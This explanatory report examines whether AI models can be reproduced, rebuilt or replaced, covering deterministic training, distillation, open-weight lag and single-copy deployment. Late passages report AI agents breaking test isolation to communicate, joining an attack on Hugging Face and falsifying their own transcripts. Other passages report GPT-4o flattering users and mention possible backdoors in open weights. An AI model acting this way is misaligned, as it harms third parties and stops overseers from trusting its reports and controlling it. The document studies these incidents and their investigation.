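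The method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with 23 million weights, which they trained from scratch, and on GPT-2, an old language model with 117 million weights, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. The original training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per training step, although the auditor had to correct only about 20 roundings in each step. The researchers left training across many chips for future work. A company that relied on this method to recreate lost weights would also have to keep the log safe, which is another large file.

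Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the AI infrastructure company Gensyn, wrote software that avoids the differences instead of logging them. It adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip, and it always rounds once after multiplying and again after adding. It replaces extremely small numbers with zero on every chip, because Apple's chips already do. Each random number depends only on the seed and on its position in the sequence. The order of the training data stays the same however many chips are in use, and the chips combine their results in a fixed order.

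Gensyn used this software to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Training took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It stopped several times because of engineering problems. Each time, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, repeated some steps, and checked that their hashes matched those from before the stop.

Anyone can check a training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple laptop. The checker's machine does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, combines the results in the original order and compares the hash of the new weights with the published hash. One such machine can't feasibly repeat all 80,957 steps, so Gensyn hopes that many people will each check a few.

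This kind of audit requires copies of the model saved during training. To check step 50,001, an auditor needs the model as it was after step 50,000, including the running averages that the training code uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps. At the precision Donaghy and colleagues describe, each checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes, so the full set takes up about 13 terabytes. If a developer had allowed no copies during training, an auditor would have to rerun the training from step 1.

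The checkpoints would also help if Gensyn lost only the final weights. It could start from the checkpoint at step 80,900 and repeat the last 57 steps, which took about 47 seconds each, so recovering the model would take about 45 minutes. Without any checkpoints, retraining would take another four weeks on the same hardware. In principle the result would be identical, but the paper doesn't report a complete second run. A rerun also depends on Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, which the paper describes as proprietary.

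Exactness made the training much slower. On the same 48 GPUs, Open-1B's software processed about a fifth as many tokens per second as an optimised PyTorch version, and computing a hash after every step slowed it by another 22%. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B scores worse than OLMo 2 1B on most of the tests in the paper. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the slowdown, especially from hashing.

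A company that still has its old type of GPU may not face this much overhead. Yang and colleagues cite losses of up to 20% from fixing the order of addition on one kind of GPU. Most of Open-1B's overhead comes from the stricter requirement that results match on very different kinds of chip. Such matching would help outside auditors, and a company whose old GPUs had worn out or were no longer made.

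### DeepSeek's deterministic training

Open-1B is tiny compared with the leading models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, about a thousand times as many. Yang and colleagues describe the software that trained it as deterministic from end to end. DeepSeek's own report says the company made its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, deterministic throughout training and use "with minimal performance overhead".

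DeepSeek says it did this partly by giving parts of a GPU separate storage spaces and adding up the contents in a fixed order. Previously, each part added its result to a shared total as it finished. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, which could choose a different method when the number of inputs changed. Its engineers wanted to be able to repeat a fault exactly so that they could find the cause when the model's error suddenly jumped during training.

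An exact rerun of V4 would need more than deterministic kernels. The training software randomly rounds some of its adjustments up or down so that the chips exchange less data, and a rerun would have to make the same random choices. When the error jumps, an automatic system goes back a short way and temporarily changes the method, which a rerun would have to do at the same points. During the later stages, DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any task for a more urgent one, and hardware failures are common.

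None of this makes an exact rerun impossible, and the logs of answers and tool results would help. But DeepSeek's account of V4's training doesn't mention a second full run that ended with the same weights. DeepSeek's claim is also about determinism, which Donaghy and colleagues define as getting the same result each time on the same machine with the same software. DeepSeek could meet that definition and still get different weights on another type of GPU.

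### How different would the new model be?

If the company can't repeat the training run exactly, it can still follow the old recipe and get a closely related model. Researchers have studied how similar such models are by repeating a recipe with different random seeds, which changes the starting weights and usually the order of the data.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size usually had about the same average accuracy, but their individual answers differed much more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models from different runs scored about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, that would mean giving the same answer about 63% of the time. Two of the ten largest models were clear outliers in accuracy,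 and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

So a customer who looked only at average scores might not notice that the company had replaced the model, while a customer who relied on particular answers probably would. The energy supplier might have spent months adjusting its instructions until the assistant handled disputed bills correctly, and some of that work might not carry over to the new model.

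Results on tests of specific behaviours can vary a lot between training runs. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million weights. Three versions trained on identical data failed one behaviour test 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report as their margin of error. A developer who tested only one run of each training recipe could therefore put too much trust in a small difference between them.

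Safety training doesn't remove the problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a Llama model with about a billion weights scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed. All the versions started from the same pre-trained model, so the difference arose during fine-tuning.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for a company that has to start from scratch. Two small models' results on the same safety tests had a correlation of 0.984 when the models shared a pre-training run, but 0.811 when they shared only the pre-training data and the safety training. Repeating pre-training with the original seed helped very little, because rounding differences still led to a different model.

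This last result is somewhat at odds with Srivastava and colleagues' earlier finding that changing the GPU type affected a model much less than changing the order of its data. But their models were smaller and their training was much shorter, so rounding differences had less time to grow. The company would have to do something closer to full pre-training, so it shouldn't expect the old seed to reproduce the old model unless it has also controlled the arithmetic.

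The company could run the old safety tests again on the new model, but it couldn't reuse the old results, and testers would also need to look for new weaknesses. All these studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models might differ less from one training run to the next. Few developers would pay to train a leading model several times to find out.

### What a rerun would cost

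Retraining the model should cost less than developing it did, because the company already knows which recipe works. Companies rarely publish the cost of repeating a leading model's training, but DeepSeek has published enough about V4-Pro for a rough estimate of what repeating its pre-training would cost.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its weights for any one token, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens:

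6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The PyTorch version of Open-1B reached 27% to 40% of that speed, depending on how many GPUs shared the work. At those rates, repeating V4-Pro's pre-training would take 7 to 10 million GPU-hours, or four to six weeks on 10,000 H100s. If the company could rent them for $2 an hour each, it would cost roughly $13 million to $20 million.

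If exactness slowed the run as much as it did for Open-1B, it would take 20 to 30 weeks on the same 10,000 GPUs and cost about $67 million to $100 million. With an overhead closer to the 20% that Yang and colleagues cite, exactness would add only a few million dollars. These figures leave out later training, the extra computing for very long texts, staff, and any business the company lost while it had no model to sell. By comparison, Open-1B took about 32,000 GPU-hours, or $64,000 at the same price.

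Hardware and data might be harder for the company to get than money. It would have to find thousands of suitable GPUs at short notice, and for an exact rerun it might need an old type that few suppliers still offered. It might also have deleted some of the data since the first run, for example because a copyright holder had objected. Without that data, it could train a similar model, perhaps a better one, but it couldn't reproduce the original weights.

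An exact rerun is also an inefficient backup, because the materials for it take up more space than the weights. V4-Pro's weights would fill 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each, while its training text would fill about 130 terabytes at four bytes per token, not counting logs. A company careful enough to keep all of that would almost certainly have kept a copy of the weights too. A developer who wanted only one copy of a model to exist would have to destroy part of the training pipeline as well as the spare copies of the weights.

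## Could outsiders rebuild the system without its creator?

Suppose the AI company behind the energy supplier's assistant goes bankrupt and deletes everything, including the weights, checkpoints and training data. That exact model is gone, but the supplier only needs an assistant that answers questions about bills and pays refunds, and another company might be able to provide one. People therefore depend less on a model's creator if someone else could quickly build a system that does the same job.

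### What a rebuild needs

Anyone attempting a rebuild needs computing power, data, algorithms and practical know-how.

Outsiders can buy computing power if the sellers and their governments are willing to serve them, but getting enough of it is difficult. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading AI systems, and that costs at the leading edge multiply by 2 to 3.5 each year. They conclude that most countries could run and govern AI models on their own territory but couldn't train new ones at the leaders' pace.

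But a follower often needs less computing power than the pioneer did. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126 and took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 146 and took a fifth as many operations. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. It apparently took less than a tenth of the training computation, although Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Followers can use methods and data that the pioneers didn't have, and don't have to repeat the pioneers' failed experiments.

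Outsiders can get some of the training data for free. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on public datasets, using at most a few GPUs for most of their experiments. The model sorts search results by relevance, and they report that it performs competitively with similar models that other researchers built on existing weights. They don't expect to match the leading companies' general-purpose models this way.

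Private data is harder to get. Outsiders couldn't reconstruct the mining company's forty years of drilling records from public sources, though they could buy them if the company were willing to sell, or steal them if its security were poor. Companies collect records of what users ask and how they react to the answers mostly by having users, so a new company would have to launch a worse product first and learn from its customers.

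Outsiders can get algorithms in more ways than they can get any other input. Researchers publish many of them, employees carry them to new jobs, and rivals can sometimes infer them from what a product does. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published its method. OpenAI's release had already shown everyone else that the approach worked, which was valuable to know because most ideas in the field fail.

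The last input is practical know-how, such as how to mix the training data, which warning signs to ignore, and what to do when the model's error suddenly jumps. A company can hire people who have it or learn it slowly from its own mistakes. Figures from the information company Thomson Reuters give a rough idea of the cost. In 2026 it further trained open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba for legal, tax and news work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Thomson* that the final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000, while the whole effort cost about $40 million. Most of that went on reusable research, engineering and experiments.

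The final run therefore accounted for only about 1% of the total. The rest bought know-how, but also things like legal experts' time. Still, a rival with the exact recipe for the final run could avoid much of the expense, which is one reason AI companies protect their recipes as well as their weights.

### Rebuilding from the answers

Distillation lets a rival obtain some of the creator's work without the recipe or the weights. Suppose a rival wants to match the AI company's customer-service model but can use it only as a customer does, by paying for answers to its questions.

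The rival starts by writing a large set of prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as explaining bills, comparing tariffs and handling refunds. It sends them to the AI company's model, usually called the teacher, records the answers and throws out the bad ones. To find the bad ones, it can use a program to check the arithmetic in answers about bills, and it can run any computer code the teacher has written.

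Next, the rival takes a student model that has already been through pre-training. This may be its own model or an open-weight one. It trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − log *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) − …

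Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. If that probability is 50%, the token adds 0.69 to the total (using natural logarithms). If training raises it to 90%, the token adds only 0.11.

The rival then tests the student, writes more prompts on the topics where it still does badly, and repeats the process. The rival can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers, then use those grades to train the student to earn higher ones.

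A rival who sees only a model's text gets less information than its creator would. If two words had almost the same probability, the rival sees only the one the model produced and can't tell that the other was nearly as likely. A company that distils its own model can train the new model on all the probabilities, so the new model learns more from each example.

Distillation works well for traits visible in the teacher's answers, such as their style, how the teacher breaks a problem into steps, or the order in which it uses its tools. It can't transfer anything the prompts never bring out, or any reasoning the company hides from customers. It also transfers little of the broad knowledge from pre-training, because that would take an enormous number of prompts. Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation for Thomson, partly because a student typically can't surpass its teacher. As with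 quantum copy protection, how much distillation can reproduce depends on how learnable the teacher's behaviour is.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate training method, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objects that the three companies broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude.

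AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* cites Anthropic's figures of more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use, and DeepSeek on reasoning.

These are Anthropic's own counts, and they don't measure how much the companies' models improved. A rough calculation suggests that distillation supplemented ordinary training but couldn't have replaced it. If the average answer had 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. A small amount of well-chosen text can still matter a lot late in training, when the model already has broad knowledge and is learning how to use it.

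A creator can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or, as in the Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised, by giving worse answers to suspected competitors. But it can't stop distillation completely while it sells answers to the public, because a rival needs the same answers that other customers buy.

### How long a leading model stays unique

Independent testers can estimate how quickly outsiders catch up by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones. This comparison probably overstates how long a leading model is unique, since another company's closed model may match it sooner. In June 2026 the security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, advised readers to assume that Anthropic's closest rivals were no more than a few months behind, and open models less than a year.

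Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient condition. The index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew to six months.

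The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the new figures aren't evidence that open-weight models are steadily closing the gap.

Epoch warns that even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public test results. Leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so outsiders may be further behind those models than they can tell.

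Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary more when tests measure a single ability. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how well models carry out computer attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack without help. On the networks, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because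 it has fewer networks than short tasks.

On the short tasks, AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to a closed model from five months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the same model about eight months behind the leaders in its overall assessment. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test based on photographs of furniture assembly. The estimates vary by a factor of two depending on what the testers measure, so four months is not a fixed delay.

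AISI also made its comparisons before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that did much better on its cyber tests than any earlier model. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was an early test. Moonshot released the model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026, and TechInformed later reported that the company had published the weights under its own licence. A week after the model's release, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

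The first test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets credit for each stage of turning a vulnerability into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any program on the target. The most capable models in the assessment reached that stage for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

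The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

The institutes call their results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network has no staff defending it and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so they were comparing K3 with versions the public can't use.

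The technology news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's large gap on exploits. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from the public versions of closed models, those models' safeguards would have blocked many of the answers it needed. This is plausible but unproven. Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was "somewhat distilled" and overall at least four months behind the leading models, probably six. He thought it was closer to them in later training than in pre-training, as one would expect if part of its ability came from other models' answers.

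### Why equal scores don't make equal systems

A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and two models with the same average score can be good at different ones. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, Thomson averaged 78.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 79.5, but in coding Thomson scored 39.9 and Opus 57.4. A law firm might use either, but a software company that switched from Opus to Thomson because of its average would get a model much worse at coding. K3 had the best coding score of all ten models in the same comparison, but it couldn't complete any exploits for the V8 engine.

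Test scores also depend on how much computation a model uses. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot reported all of K3's scores at maximum effort, where it typically used many more tokens than other companies' models did in similar tests. A customer who can't afford that much computation for every question will get worse results than the scores suggest. But a follower's model can also cost less to run. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it based these figures on advertised prices and DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

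A system can score well on capability and still have weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind the leading closed models in capability but far behind in safety. K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks in the joint assessment. If the energy supplier replaced its assistant with an equally capable rebuild, the supplier would have to test for itself whether users could persuade the new assistant to pay false refunds.

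Most customers also use a model as part of a larger system, and the other parts may be harder or easier to replace than the model. Thomson Reuters ran a blind comparison of its model, Thomson, with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which experts rated more than 3,000 conversations. Thomson had access to licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while the other systems had access to the web. The experts preferred Thomson overall and clearly preferred it for legal questions, but the results for general questions were mixed. An outsider who copied Thomson's weights but had no access to the databases would lack much of that advantage.

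Good software around a model can also make up for a weaker model. Schneier describes how a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few abilities of Anthropic's Mythos that outsiders could verify. The company wrote a better harness, the ordinary code that gives a model its tools and controls how the model is used. Schneier adds that Fable, a restricted version of Mythos, differed mainly in relying less on a harness. The Prague system might therefore be a good substitute only if its user is a specialist who can maintain the harness.

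A rebuild by another company will probably differ from the original more than the repeated training runs in PolyPythias differed from each other. Customers may spend more time adapting to the new model than finding it.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The best-known support for the argument that know-how is hard to transfer comes from the history of nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with American weapons scientists. The scientists explained that their computer programs couldn't predict everything about an explosion, so designers relied on judgement they had developed over years of tests and work alongside more experienced colleagues.

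MacKenzie and Spinardi use the term tacit knowledge for skill that people can use but can't fully put into words. They argue that if every country stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, this skill would be lost as the people who had it died. Someone could still build a bomb later, but it would be more like inventing it again than following instructions.

Their historical evidence is that later countries didn't find the work easy, even with a lot of written information. The American project took about three years. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and tested its own in 1949, four years after the American test. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain took more than five years to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one. Both countries also had to build reactors and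 produce plutonium, so missing know-how can't explain all of the delay.

The United States later had trouble repeating some of its own work. A plant in Tennessee made a classified warhead material known as Fogbank until 1989. When the government started refurbishing old warheads about a decade later, it needed more of the material. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the refurbishment's cost and delayed it by at least a year.

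Engineers rebuilt the process from the surviving records, but the new material had faults. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that a modern cleaning step had removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The old process had depended on that impurity, but the original workers hadn't known that it mattered. Asking them to write down everything they knew would therefore not have been enough.

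A hidden ingredient of this kind could enter AI training in many places. For example, an old filter might remove certain web pages for a reason no one remembers, and a model trained without the filter might turn out worse. Lin and colleagues see failed reproductions as good training for students, who learn by working out whether the cause is an error in the code, a different setting, or chance.

But there are three good reasons to expect know-how to spread more easily in AI than in weapons design. The first is that most of the process is software. A company that keeps its code and settings has recorded the forgotten filter whether or not anyone understood it, while the Fogbank records left out an impurity that nobody had measured. Engineers can also change one thing in a small training experiment and rerun it in hours. Some faults appear only in very large runs, though, and only companies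 with very large computers can practise on those.

Knowledge of how to build these systems also spreads when people change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released the first Claude model in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. They needed a lot of money and computing power, but they didn't have to work out from scratch how to train a large language model. Weapons designers, by contrast, work under secrecy laws and can't set up a competing laboratory.

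Companies and universities also publish a lot of research. Chen and colleagues cite the growing shared knowledge about building leading models as one reason a small team could build Thomson. Its technical team had no more than three dozen people and never used more than 368 GPUs. Shared knowledge is less help at the front of the field, because the leading companies keep many details of their newest models private.

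The short lag of open-weight models is the best evidence that tacit knowledge isn't a lasting barrier between AI companies. But the companies that catch up quickly, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, already have experienced staff and have built several generations of models. Their speed doesn't show that a government department or an energy supplier could do the same after the creator disappeared. A newcomer would have to hire people from companies like these or buy from them.

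Fogbank is a much better comparison for an unusual system. If a single laboratory used its own hardware and methods to train an analog machine of the kind Hinton describes, few people elsewhere would have relevant experience. They might have no papers to read or former employees to hire, and once the machine failed, they would have no answers from it to imitate.

### Starting from someone else's weights

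Most organisations that want their own model can download an open-weight one instead of building one from scratch. This protects them if the original developer withdraws its service, but people disagree about whether it also lets them carry on without the developer.

Lin and colleagues argue that having only a model's weights may leave an organisation at a dead end. They want models to be "fully open and sovereign", meaning that every dataset, set of weights and computation used to produce the model, directly or indirectly, is public and none depends on anything proprietary.

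Their search model meets this definition because anyone can download the pre-training text, the relevance data, the code and the settings. A fine-tuned version of an open-weight model doesn't meet it if the original developer hasn't released the original model's pre-training data and recipe. The researchers admit that the tracing has to stop somewhere, so they treat a standard collection of web text as a starting point and don't require tracing it back to every writer whose work is in it. They require a rerun to give comparable results, but not identical weights.

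Critics have two main objections to relying on open-weight models. The first is that users can't check what went into the model. Developers may have trained in political bias or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Running the model on an isolated machine doesn't remove either. Further training can correct the faults that testers look for, but tests can't show that no others remain.

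The other objection is that the developer may stop releasing new versions or release them on worse terms. The organisation could keep and fine-tune the model it has. But to remove some of the original data, change the data mixture or try a different architecture, it would need the earlier stages of the training pipeline, which it doesn't have. It would fall behind as newer models appeared elsewhere.

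Chen and colleagues argue that a model can be called sovereign even if it began with another company's weights, because independence is a matter of degree. They acknowledge that some readers will find this strange. Full pre-training is too expensive for most organisations, while further training of an existing model gives them a useful amount of control now. Each new generation can start from the organisation's own previous model, so after a few generations, they argue, the original dependence becomes "increasingly tenuous and of little relevance".

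Thomson provides some evidence that further training can change a great deal. That training raised the average score of Alibaba's larger model from 73.0 to 78.5, and its political neutrality score from 51.5 to 97.3. Its score for resisting adversarial prompts fell slightly, from 95.9 to 93.4, as did its coding score. Thomson Reuters ran these tests itself. It has described only the first generation so far, so its account of what happens after several generations is a prediction.

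The two groups are partly talking about different kinds of dependence. Thomson Reuters can keep improving its model through any number of generations without Alibaba's permission or help. But each generation inherits the previous generation's weights, so a backdoor that no training example affects could survive all of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the data used to train the open-weight model, and that recent research suggests some properties from pre-training may resist later changes.

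A fully open pipeline would help outsiders rebuild a system, but Lin and colleagues point out that another organisation may lack the computing power or expertise to use it. They also note that a company with a secret pipeline can be entirely independent. So far, their demonstration covers one small model with one job.

If Thomson Reuters wanted a different architecture or cleaner data, it would have to pre-train a model itself or find another supplier. By the estimate for an ordinary rerun of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, renting the computing power for pre-training on that scale would cost less than the $40 million Thomson Reuters has already spent. But the estimate applies only to a company that already has a working recipe and trillions of tokens of suitable text, and Thomson Reuters may have neither because it has only started from someone else's weights.

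## What can developers no longer do when only one copy exists?

An AI company could run the energy supplier's assistant from a single machine, with no backup, no checkpoint and no practical way to repeat the training. Customers would get the same answers about their bills as before. But the company's engineers would have to run every experiment on the machine those customers were using and couldn't undo a bad change.

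### Testing away from customers

AI companies normally test a new version of a model while the old one stays in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests ChatGPT updates. Engineers run the new version on sets of test questions, and expert staff spend time talking to it. With the most advanced models, people inside and outside the company also try to provoke harmful behaviour. A small number of users then try the new version before everyone else gets it.

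In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in a test of hacking skills, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. If 20,000 agents had needed only an hour each, a system that could do one task at a time would have taken more than two years to do the same work. A single digital machine can often do several tasks at once, but only as many as its hardware can handle.

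About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Running a test on copies doesn't make it safe, but it lets developers avoid using the system that customers depend on.

A company with one machine could take the assistant offline at night to test it, but customers would have no service during the test. Engineers would also have to disconnect the billing database and remove the credentials for the payments system, so the assistant would be tested under different conditions from those it works in. If it learned from its conversations, testing would also change it. After a night with testers who tried to trick it into giving false refunds, it might treat honest customers differently.

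### Restoring an earlier version

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. By Sunday its staff could see that the new version was flattering users, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

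Without the previous version, OpenAI could still have changed the model's instructions, but removing the fault itself would have required further training, and the company didn't yet know what to correct. Four days after the rollback began, it had only an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. Until it had retrained the model, OpenAI would have had to either keep offering the flattering model or take it offline.

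A developer with only one copy could make changes through adapters, the small sets of extra weights that customers can add to Taalas's chips, so that engineers can restore the old behaviour by removing the adapter. However, a small adapter can't make every change that full training can. The developer could instead record each change to the weights and reverse it later. But a record detailed enough to recover the old version is a backup, so a developer committed to having only one copy couldn't keep it.

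### Comparing a changed model with the original

OpenAI also uses the old version in A/B tests, where some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Both groups use ChatGPT at the same time, so a holiday or a big news story affects them equally.

With one copy, the energy supplier could only compare this week with last week. If complaints rose after an update in January, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the new model or the first large heating bills of the winter.

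The AI company could save the old version's answers to a fixed set of questions before each update, then compare them with the new version's. This would cost very little, but nobody could ask the old version a new question after the update. That would have been a serious problem with GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. Once users complained, engineers with only saved answers might have found that none came from the kind of conversation in which the flattery appeared.

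Finding the cause of a fault can require comparing more than two versions of a system. If an update contains five changes, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of them. A developer who can copy the system can build the few combinations that look suspicious and compare them. With only one system, the developer has to add and remove changes in turn, and anything a change leaves behind affects the next result.

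Developers can draw the wrong conclusion even from a good comparison. The flattering version did well in OpenAI's A/B test because users liked it. Some of the company's expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings and released it.

### Examinations that may damage the model

Researchers sometimes study a model by setting part of the network to zero to see which abilities disappear, or by deliberately training the model to be harmful. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking tasks, to estimate what a malicious user might do with the weights. A company would be unwise to run such experiments on its only copy of a model if customers relied on that copy for work such as paying refunds.

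Engineers can reverse some of these examinations on a digital machine. For example, they can switch off part of the network while it processes one question, without changing the stored weights. This requires some downtime and carries a small risk of error. But harmful training can change weights throughout the network, and nobody can reverse it without a record of the old values.

Researchers would have to run examinations of this kind on a different model and hope that the results carried over. Tests on a substitute could show which kinds of attack tend to work, but Chang and colleagues' comparison of separately trained models suggests that such tests might miss a weakness found only in the system in use.

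### Replaying an incident

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate what its agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages the agents exchanged. They also used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

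The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. A small fraction of the agents' communication was also missing from the data. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI had also asked the three people to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

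According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

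Investigators can't tell from transcripts alone what an agent would have done in other circumstances, or whether a training run reinforced the behaviour. They need to run the same model again with something changed to test other circumstances, and would ideally compare checkpoints from before and after the training run to see its effect.

If the supplier's assistant had paid a false refund, for example, engineers could load the same weights and running state into 100 copies with no access to real money, then replay the customer's messages to each. One replay would prove little, because the assistant's replies are partly random. But if 30 copies paid the refund under the old instructions and only 2 paid it under new ones, the engineers would have good evidence that the new instructions helped.

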